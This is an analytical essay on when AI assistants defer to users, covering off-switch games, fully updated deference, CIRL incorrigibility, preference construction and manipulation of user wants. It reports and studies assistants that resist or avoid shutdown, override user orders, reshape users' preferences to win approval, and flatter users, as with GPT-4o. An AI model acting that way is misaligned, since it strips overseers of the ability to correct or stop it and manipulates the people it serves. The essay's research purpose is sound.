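Suppose the human knows U and decides rationally, allowing the action if U is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise. Then acting is worth E[U] on average, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

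For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user blocks the action whenever it would do harm. An assistant that is 95% sure the action is good should still defer, but it gains only half a point by doing so (9.5 versus 9).

The argument depends on the user's decision being linked to U. If lightning were as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, an assistant that left itself exposed to it would get at most 2 in this example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an assistant has a reason to defer when it is uncertain what people want and expects their decisions to reflect those wants.

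### Users who make mistakes

Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4.

| User's error rate | Act at once | Ask, then decide | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
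| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At error rates up to 40%, asking and deferring give the same result, because an assistant that asks would follow the user's answer anyway. At 50%, it would go ahead even if the user said no.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Here G is 6 and L is 4. Deferring is the best choice while

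e < min(G, L) / (G + L).

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the assistant should defer only if the user makes fewer mistakes than the assistant would by following its own best guess. An assistant that is 60% sure should defer only to users who are wrong less than 40% of the time, and one that is 99% sure only to users who are wrong less than 1% of the time. The effort of deciding lowers this limit. If that effort is worth 3 points in the main example, deferring beats acting only when the user's error rate is below 10%.

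Neth shows how low the limit can be. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and deferring to an infallible Alice has one of 40.5. If Alice's reply misrepresents her preferences more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was to make assistants defer even if their designers couldn't describe people's preferences correctly. With fallible users, whether an assistant defers depends on its prior, which may be just as hard for designers to get right.

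Designers could try to keep the assistant uncertain about what the user wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that an assistant will leave the off switch working for a fallible user only if it has this uncertainty. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an assistant with too much uncertainty keeps waiting for approval and is too inefficient to be useful. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

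People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by dividing the utility U by a number β in the Bradley–Terry formula. Here, a larger β means the person makes more mistakes. If β is 5, a user facing a gain or loss of 10 decides wrongly about 12% of the time, and deferring is worth 4.8, compared with 2 for acting. If the gain or loss is only 1, the user is wrong 45% of the time, and acting is worth slightly more than deferring, 0.2 compared with 0.15. The assistant should therefore leave important decisions to such a user and make trivial ones itself.

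Some people make serious mistakes about important matters too. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a toddler rides alone to preschool in a driverless car. They argue that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because a toddler has limited ability to reason about the car. They add that this reasoning clearly doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

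### Learning from orders without always obeying them

An assistant can also treat a user's orders as evidence of what the user wants, and sometimes disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of its user does at least as well on average by inferring preferences from orders as by always obeying. If the user makes mistakes, it does strictly better in the long run, because it can use many earlier orders to recognise a bad one. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders it judges best. Users who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

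The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the user cares about. Suppose a train-booking assistant considers only journey time and price, and the user orders a slower, more expensive train because it runs along the coast. However much the user dislikes delay or expense, that train can't be the best choice under the assistant's model, so the assistant concludes that the order is a mistake and books another. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

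Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps in the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. If it uses their recommended method of inference, it should find that it would have followed nearly every order that some set of tastes could explain. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably leaves something out, and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, this precaution helped when features were missing and did no harm when the model was complete. They advise designers to err on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

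This advice suits personal assistants because they can easily mistake unusual tastes for poor judgement. If an assistant counts every disagreement with its prediction as a user error, it will judge a user with rare tastes to be careless and take over the decisions where it understands them least. It should instead estimate the user's error rate from decisions the user later regretted or reversed.

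### Facts that only the assistant knows

Deferring can be the worse choice even when the user reasons correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

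| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers without saying which code it has, the user should let the code run on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which is worth (5 − 1)/4 = 1 on average. Without further communication, the assistant does best to run old code at once and defer only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. With old code, it bypasses even a perfectly rational user because it knows that the code can do little harm.

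If the assistant first tells the user which code it has, the user can make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer to a rational user without loss if it can tell them everything it has observed. But they find that a limited message, or a better-informed user, can give the assistant reason to defer less often, because the two can then coordinate on a plan in which the assistant acts alone more often. Before asking whether to book a train, an assistant should therefore tell the user what it knows about the connection, the refund rules and the engineering works, so that the user doesn't have to decide with less information than the assistant has.

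### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

The assistant gains less from deferring as it learns more. Suppose the action worth +10 or −10 can wait a day, and the assistant could use that time to read the user's messages and then judge, with a 1% chance of error, whether the action is good. Deferring now to a user who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5, while learning first and then deciding alone is worth 5.9, so the assistant has a reason to keep control.

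This is the basis of an objection to assistance games called fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. The argument runs as follows:

1. An uncertain assistant lets people stop it because their decision reveals something about what they want.
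2. It could learn the same thing by observing them, and would rather do that and then act.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it behaves as if it had a fixed utility function, even if some uncertainty remains.
4. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can act on its better estimate later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision, but they note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself.

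Defenders of assistance games reply that an assistant's refusal to stop is a problem only if the assistant is wrong. An assistant that refuses because it believes stopping would harm the user will usually be right if its prior gives some probability to the user's true utility function and it updates correctly. A wrong refusal must come from a prior that excludes the truth or from poor reasoning. Developers may produce assistants with these flaws if they reward effective action more than accurate beliefs. On this view, the objection only combines two familiar problems.

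Critics can accept all of this and still worry. Developers want an off switch largely because they don't expect to write down a prior that leads to the right answer, even with unlimited evidence. If uncertainty makes an assistant defer only when its prior is good enough, then uncertainty doesn't solve that problem. It may still help while the assistant has a lot to learn. An assistant may also learn fairly easily that people want to be able to stop it, long before it learns everything else they value.

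The fourth step, about avoiding shutdown, matters most for a powerful system that acts on an estimate of human values in general, where a mistake could be irreversible. A booking assistant has little power to stop a user from closing the program. It is also unlikely to have learned everything about one person, since tastes change and, as Revelt and Train's households suggest, past choices mainly help to predict similar ones. But it can easily become too sure of a particular taste. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it decides that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

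Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure you want vanilla and thinks people name the wrong flavour 1% of the time. After you ask for chocolate, it is still 91% sure you want vanilla. If it treats each request as independent evidence, a second request lowers this to 9%, so it gives you chocolate. But if it attributes both requests to the same bias, repeating the request barely lowers its confidence. An assistant that explains away disagreement like this is hard to correct, however often it lets the user speak.

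### Mistakes that uncertainty doesn't cover

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an assistant can ignore its user when a programming error makes it misjudge what an action might be worth. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. One assistant in ten has an error that makes it read the −50 as +54. It therefore believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and since both are more than 1, it takes that action whatever the user says.

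One time in twenty, the assistant is faulty and the user loses 50, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the user can't expect to gain from the assistant, whatever orders they give. Adding a stop instruction doesn't help if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey it, because a faulty assistant will judge that stopping means giving up a good result.

If the programmers make the assistant stop whenever the user says so, the user can order the safe action and stop an assistant that disobeys. This plan is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the benefit disappears if the assistant can avoid the point where the stop instruction works. Carey also considers rewarding the assistant for stopping. A large reward leads even a correct assistant to stop when it should continue. If the reward only makes up for what the assistant expects to lose by stopping, the assistant may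 still avoid the stop instruction whenever doing so brings a small extra benefit. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system has errors.

This applies to one user's preferences as much as to human values in general. An assistant that has wrongly learned that someone enjoys long stopovers might be uncertain only about how much they enjoy them. A bank's requirement that the user approve purchases above a certain amount is a simple form of Carey's module, because the assistant's estimate of the user's tastes doesn't affect it.

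Whether an assistant defers can also depend on how its user can refuse. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot then does better to ignore the instruction and propose the other action in the next round. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this problem because the human can use it to ask for another proposal, so "switch off" no longer gives the robot a reason to continue. A booking assistant could offer separate buttons for "not this train" and "stop looking".

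### Giving the user control through one action

An assistant can give users control without formally leaving the decision to them if it responds strongly enough to what they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an assistant corrigible if the user can steer it to any goal they might have, whatever it believed at the start. In their block-building game, only the robot that expected people to signal their goal met this standard.

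Their method has the robot reason through several imagined players. It starts with a person who builds alone, then a robot that interprets that person's moves, then a person who chooses moves by predicting how that robot will respond. The real robot interprets the user as this last person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if three conditions hold:

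- the robot knows the list of possible goals, and the user has one of them firmly in mind;
- the reasoning links each goal to at least one action that no other goal shares;
- using that action to signal the goal doesn't make the finished result any worse.

The theorem also assumes that both players are perfectly rational and that the user knows the robot's starting beliefs. The method takes little computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

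The tests were calculations for the two-shape game, over a range of starting beliefs and levels of human rationality, with no human participants. They confirm the theorem but show little about how real people would signal. When the robot started 99% sure of the wrong shape, the user sometimes had to choose very precisely for the signal to work, because the imagined person could have only an extremely slight reason to prefer one move.

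People who don't signal what they want can lose control of what gets built if the robot expects signals. Suppose, as before, that 25% of people want shape X, which needs the next block at the side, and the rest want Y, which allows either position. A robot that assumes people build as if they were alone always builds Y, so it is right 75% of the time. A robot that expects signals is right every time if people send them. But if people build as if alone, half of those who want Y put the block at the side, and the robot wrongly builds X for them, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. Expecting signals makes the robot right more often if more than a third of the people who want Y deliberately signal it.

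A message such as "No, the slow one" is easy for the user to send and much clearer than the position of a block. Here the assistant should follow the theorem and treat the message as decisive. It can still mention a missed connection, but it should not quietly weigh the user's words against its prior.

### Reasons to defer that don't depend on accuracy

Many people would object to an assistant making all their decisions, even if they liked every outcome, because they think some decisions are theirs to make. The arguments so far don't account for this objection. They support deferring only as a way to get a better result, so they would allow an assistant to make all of people's decisions if it predicted their preferences better than they did themselves.

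The calculation can include part of this objection. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that an action worth +10 or −10 is good, and the user errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 9 on average and deferring 8.5. Deferring is better if the user values having made the choice at more than half a point. Someone planning a honeymoon may value choosing the hotel much more than that.

But a right to choose, unlike a taste for choosing, limits what the assistant may do even when it estimates that acting would be better. If users had only the taste, the assistant could overrule anyone it judged not to care enough about deciding, or whose mistake would be serious enough. Users may spend their own money on a train the assistant thinks is poor value, without having to prove that they are good at choosing trains. The right is strongest when the decision mainly affects the person making it and they understand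 what they are choosing. It is weaker when a choice puts other people at risk, and it doesn't extend to the toddler in the driverless car.

Accountability is a separate reason to leave a decision to the user, and it can apply even when the user would prefer not to decide. A manager who dismisses an employee should be able to explain why and answer for the decision. If an assistant made the choice and the manager only forwarded the letter, the employee can't question anyone who weighed the reasons. The assistant may gather the evidence and even predict the manager's decision correctly, but a correct prediction doesn't enable the manager to justify the dismissal. Accountability therefore requires the user to consider the reasons before approving a decision.

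Some decisions also change the person who makes them. Someone choosing between nursing and music will probably acquire different tastes in each career, and might be glad of either choice afterwards. An accurate forecast of their later satisfaction wouldn't settle which person they should become. Small decisions can do this too. A teenager who plans a first trip alone may choose a worse train than the assistant would, but learns to read a timetable and live with a mistake. An assistant that considered only how well the trip went would take over when the teenager was planning badly, which is when they have the most to learn.

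### When users would rather not choose

Having to choose can also be a burden. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether it should switch itself off before picking up a mug, rinsing a soapy plate or touching a sofa cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would need so much attention that it would be useless in practice. Decisions like these don't affect anyone's right to choose or personal growth, and the accuracy argument also favours acting without asking.

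People may want to hand over larger decisions too. Someone who is ill or grieving may be relieved when the assistant chooses the train, the hotel and the restaurant. If users have a right to make their own decisions, they can also decide to delegate, and an assistant that insists on returning every choice doesn't respect that decision. The accountability argument still limits what they can delegate. A manager who hands over the paperwork for a dismissal remains responsible for the dismissal.

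It takes a user much less effort to delegate a kind of decision once than to approve each case. A user might say, "Book any train under £60 that gets me there by noon, and leave the choice of hotel to me." The assistant can then act alone within those terms, but it should return the decision to the user when a case falls outside what they plausibly had in mind. Permission to "book the usual train", given when the fare was about £30, doesn't cover a day when the only seats left cost £400.

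## How far can answers be trusted, and what does asking do to the user?

When a user answers a question or sets a price limit, the assistant treats that as evidence of what they want. The value-of-information rule assumes that the preference existed before the assistant asked and that asking doesn't change the user. Experiments with real people contradict both assumptions, though not for every preference.

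### Different questions, different preferences

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had gamblers choose between two bets and later name the lowest price they would accept for each. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* gives this typical pair, in chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss |
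|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) |

The safer bet and the long shot are each worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. For that 87%, an assistant that asked which bet they preferred would reach the opposite conclusion from one that asked what each bet was worth to them.

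Someone with such preferences can lose money without placing a bet. Suppose they value the long shot at $4 and the safer bet at $2, but would rather have the safer bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $4, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for $2. They are $2 poorer and hold nothing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with an experiment that guarded against thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and people who book an occasional train get little of these.

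Naming a price seems to draw attention to the sums of money at stake, because both are in dollars. When the prizes were not money but things such as cinema passes and dinners, reversals between people's choices and their prices fell from 41% to 24%. Choosing favours whichever option is better on the most important feature. In one problem, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. When others were asked to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for saving more lives.

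Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* presents the view that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. This is most likely when the decision is important, complex and unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a house or an operation. *Values and preferences* points out that if "constructed" only means sensitive to context, all preferences are constructed. For an assistant, whether a preference is constructed matters less than how much the user's answer would change if the assistant asked in another reasonable way.

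Some answers don't reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study in which people gave almost random answers when they were asked the same political questions again months later. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate, and the order of the options can change their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters of AI output reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

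Most answers are steadier than this. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. People took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so most often when their other answers implied that the two patients were almost equally deserving. If answers about trains were right 80% to 94% of the time, the question worth 2.4 points with a truthful answer would be worth 1.1 to 2.0.

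Some general preferences also seem to last. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed 530 people who had described about 22 months earlier how they wanted an AI to behave, and 92% agreed that the description still represented their preferences. However, they were looking at their own earlier words, and agreeing with a description is easier than coming up with the same one again.

### Getting better answers

An assistant learns more from a specific request than from a general statement of values. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then scored 29,347 replies from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority preferred models that others saw as strong on it. Their priorities did not predict how much they would reward longer replies, but those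 who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their scores.

The train-booking assistant should therefore show the two trains with their times and fares instead of asking how much the user values comfort or speed. But even good evidence about an individual may add little. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved their predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. They had a median of only six conversations per person.

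As with the questions about prenatal testing, it also helps to ask far from the user's point of indifference, because random slips are most common near that point, where they do least harm. The way a question is put can also change answers further from that point. The drop from 67% to 4% in the road-safety problem is probably too large to come only from people who were nearly indifferent.

A user model that allows for noise can handle random slips, but not wording that pushes everyone the same way. If "Would you like to save £26?" nudges people towards the slow train, asking again in the same words will nudge them again, and the assistant will become more confident in an answer it partly caused. It is better to vary the wording, or to ask once for a choice and once for a price. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a check of this kind, which converts people's ratings of two replies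 into a ranking and compares it with the ranking they give directly. If a user's answers disagree, the assistant should treat the preference as unsettled rather than average them.

An assistant can still misunderstand a user who answers consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Even if each person answers consistently, the assistant may misread one of them every time.

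Correcting for a user's biases automatically is harder still. De Peuter and Kaski, whose assistant tries to do this, cite a proof that an assistant can't always tell biases from wants by behaviour alone. Someone who keeps taking the slow, cheap train may dislike spending money, or may underestimate how tired the journey will make them. The assistant has to assume something about what counts as a mistake before it can treat the second case as one.

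For more important decisions, the assistant can help the user think before answering. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to consider trade-offs or other perspectives. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking at the time and again after the consequences have appeared. Few people would want either for a £22 ticket, but many might when deciding whether to move to another city. Stored answers need some care, not only because tastes gradually change but also because, as Simon et al. (2008) suggest, people construct preferences for the decision in front of them and are not bound by them later.

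### What two questions did to users' checking

Even a question that reveals a real preference can change what the user does next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as renting a flat, buying a car or arranging a group dinner. Half received the assistant's plan straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

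Every decision had three parts, and each part had a stated requirement and a preference that the participant was free to choose. A smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts. Each participant saw one correct plan and two that each broke a requirement. A faulty plan might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot every fault by comparing the plan with the list of requirements on the screen.

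| Average result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the plan unchanged (0–100) | 61 | 68 |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
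| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant, although several only narrowly. Participants rated the questions as useful, and the share of plans they wanted to change for reasons of personal preference fell from 19% to 11%, as intended. But they also checked both correct and faulty plans less.

The extra trust in faulty plans was concentrated on the topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty plan unchanged when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the part they had not, which is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. Participants also named the fault in a written request less often when it concerned a topic they had discussed (23%) than when it did not (37%).

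People who had answered questions also named the fault in fewer of the faulty plans (30%, compared with 38% for the others), but this difference could be due to chance. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they opened a plan's sources or in how much they said they trusted the assistant. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. In ordinary conversation, a question and its answer show that two people understand each other well enough to move on, so the user may feel that the topic is settled. Or the plan may look right because it visibly follows the user's choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the plan followed participants' preferences on the topics they were asked about and used a random option on the other topic.

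The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully before renting a real flat. On the other hand, the planted faults were fairly easy to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error.

### A smaller value for some questions

The value of a question should also take account of the faults that the user will no longer catch because of it. In this experiment, questions raised the acceptance of faulty plans by 13 percentage points. If a plan is faulty with probability *f* and accepting the fault loses L, asking has an additional expected loss of

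0.13 × f × L.

If one plan in ten is faulty, the extra loss is 1.3p for every pound at stake. In the earlier train example, a question was worth £1.20 when the assistant was 95% sure what the user wanted, and £7.20 when it was 70% sure. Asking also saved participants about 46 seconds of checking, worth about 15p to someone who values their time at £12 an hour. Asking therefore starts to do more harm than good when an overlooked fault would cost about £100 if the assistant is 95% sure, or about £560 if it is 70% sure. A train ticket rarely costs as much as £100, but a non-refundable holiday can easily cost £560 or more.

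The numbers are rough, since people may check real purchases more carefully than imaginary ones. They still weaken the case for asking one good question, guessing the rest and relying on the user to correct the guesses, because the question may make the user less attentive.

An assistant can limit the damage by checking its work most carefully on the topics it has just asked about. Zheng and colleagues recommend this, along with showing users which requirements the system has checked and which parts still rest on assumptions. A note such as "This train leaves when you asked, but I haven't checked the step-free route" is better than marking the whole topic as settled, which could reinforce the false impression. The assistant could also ask the user to compare the plan with their requirements before paying, though this uses up some of the time the questions saved.

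### Making the user easier to please

In this experiment, people who answered questions were more satisfied than the others, although the researchers had planted just as many faults in their plans. A developer who rewarded the assistant for user satisfaction would have counted the questions as a pure success. A more serious problem is that a system trained on satisfaction can raise a user's ratings by changing their wants into ones that are easier to serve, instead of serving their existing wants better.

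Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing people's worries about their health earns higher ratings than encouraging them to eat well. It therefore reassures Alice until she is happy to eat fast food regularly. She ends up satisfied, but with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

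Their mathematical model extends the kind of planning problem used for assistance games. In those games, θ stands for what the user wants and never changes. Here, the assistant's action at each step can change θ, and different values of θ can give the same action different scores. In another example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is zero after two rounds and 100 after three. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them and plans for more than two rounds, its best policy is always to convert him.

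Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a user has two possible sets of wants and cannot return from the second to the first. If the user's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably stop it from influencing users, because a planning horizon that removes one kind of influence can encourage another. A shorter horizon would protect Bob, because converting him benefits the system only from the third round. But clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead will not.

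Some real systems show the milder forms of this problem. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues discuss an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts and anger. They argue that training a personal assistant on its user's approval will almost inevitably have this effect, because agreement wins approval more reliably than correction does. Sycophancy is hardest to detect on matters of taste and opinion, where no fact shows that the assistant is merely echoing the user.

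*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that using AI that seeks a relationship with its users changes what they want. Such AI appeals to users most in single interactions, which is where developers usually collect ratings. With exposure, users came to see the AI more as a friend than a tool and wanted more AI companionship in future. A developer who then asked them what they wanted would find strong demand for the product, but using the product would have created that demand.

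A booking assistant has less room to influence people, but it has some, because people form some preferences while answering and the wording of its questions helps shape them. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's account of the same problem in medicine. A doctor who explains the options to a patient also helps construct the patient's preferences, and MacLean argues that the doctor should do this consciously but without dominating the patient. An assistant that can predict that its ratings will depend on the answer is in a worse position than the doctor, because it could word its question about the slow train to make the user as content as possible with a slow train.

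### Which wants should count?

If the assistant can change what a user wants, its designers have to decide which wants to judge it by. They could use the wants the user had before the assistant began. That standard respects Alice's original request and gives the assistant no credit for changing her mind afterwards, but it holds people to views they may have good reason to abandon. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system first learned his wants, it would have an incentive to convince him again whenever he began to doubt.

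An assistant that judges outcomes by the user's original wants can still have an incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would hate the life once he was living it. If the assistant goes by his original wants, it should push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

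Judging by what the user wants at each moment avoids this problem, since it takes Derek's misery into account. But by that standard, converting Bob was the best policy. Another option is to judge everything by the wants the user ends up with, which is appealing because people often understand a decision better in hindsight. But this standard constrains the assistant least, because the user's earlier objections count for nothing, and Alice's assistant easily meets it.

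Many philosophers and economists would rather ask what the user would want on reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. This would probably rule out Bob's conversion. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that these conditions themselves express a preference about preferences, namely that calm and informed ones should win. Some people feel that their truest wants emerge in emotional moments, and would not accept a judgment made when calm. A weak wish to be a different sort of person also should not automatically override a strong ordinary want.

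Someone also has to work out what the user would conclude, and an assistant that is rewarded for the result is poorly suited to do so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the standard more measurable by using how far the user still supports the whole course of events at the end. But this brings back the problem with hindsight, because the assistant may have shaped the user's views by then. The verdict also depends on when the user gives it, since Alice might approve the next morning but regret it after ten years.

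Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the assistant too cautious to be very useful.

| Judge the assistant by | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The wants the user would have developed without it | It can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them in undesirable ways |
| The user's wants at each moment, if it leaves their development unchanged | There may be almost nothing it can do |
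| The next moment only | It may choose clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| Whether every set of wants the user could come to have prefers the result to having no assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last of these is the safest for an assistant that books trains, which seldom needs to change anyone's tastes to do its job. It suits a tutor or a therapist less well, since people go to them partly to change. In those cases it helps to consider how the change happens as well as the result. Franklin and colleagues note that people also have preferences about how they are changed, and may object to being changed by means they couldn't notice even if they like the result. Unlike a student who asks to learn to enjoy poetry, a traveller whose assistant quietly talks down fast trains has not agreed to be influenced.

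When Alice asks for a burger, the assistant could remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether she wants to drop it. That is honest, but she would be answering while hungry, which the instruction was meant to guard against. The assistant could instead ask her, when she first gives the instruction, how she wants to be able to change it later. She might decide that any change takes effect the next morning, so that she can still change her mind but can't drop the instruction immediately because she is hungry.

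## When do agents stop to ask during long tasks, and when should they?

In the examples so far, the assistant has usually had one decision to make, such as which train to book. Language models now also work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by running programs, searching files, filling in forms and sending messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to organise a two-day meeting by the sea for twelve colleagues, then leaves for lunch. The agent has to find a date, compare towns, reserve hotel rooms, book trains and write to everyone, and the request leaves most of the details open.

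In a task like this, the value of a question depends on when the agent asks it. If the agent plans for Brighton when the user meant Whitby, it will have to redo every step that depended on the location, and the later it finds out, the more steps there will be. But the agent can find some missing details as it works. The user's calendar may show which week is free, and last year's invoices may show what the company pays for a room, so asking about either at the start would waste the user's time. The user may also be away from the screen, in which case the agent needs something useful to do until the answer comes.

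### How waiting reduces the value of an answer

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant the company's financial quarters, not calendar quarters. They put a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

Here V(0) is the value of learning a missing detail before starting, and V(t) is its value after *t* actions. C(t) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depend on that detail. If knowing the town is worth 10 points at the start and C is 40% when the agent asks, the answer is worth at most 6, because it can improve only the uncommitted part of the work. It may be worth less, since the agent also has to reconcile the answer with its earlier work.

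How fast C grows should depend on what information is missing. An unclear goal affects almost everything the agent does, so Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise steeply at the start. A missing input, such as which of two files holds the sales figures, affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find the right file by searching. A missing constraint, such as a spending limit, can go unnoticed until the agent breaks it.

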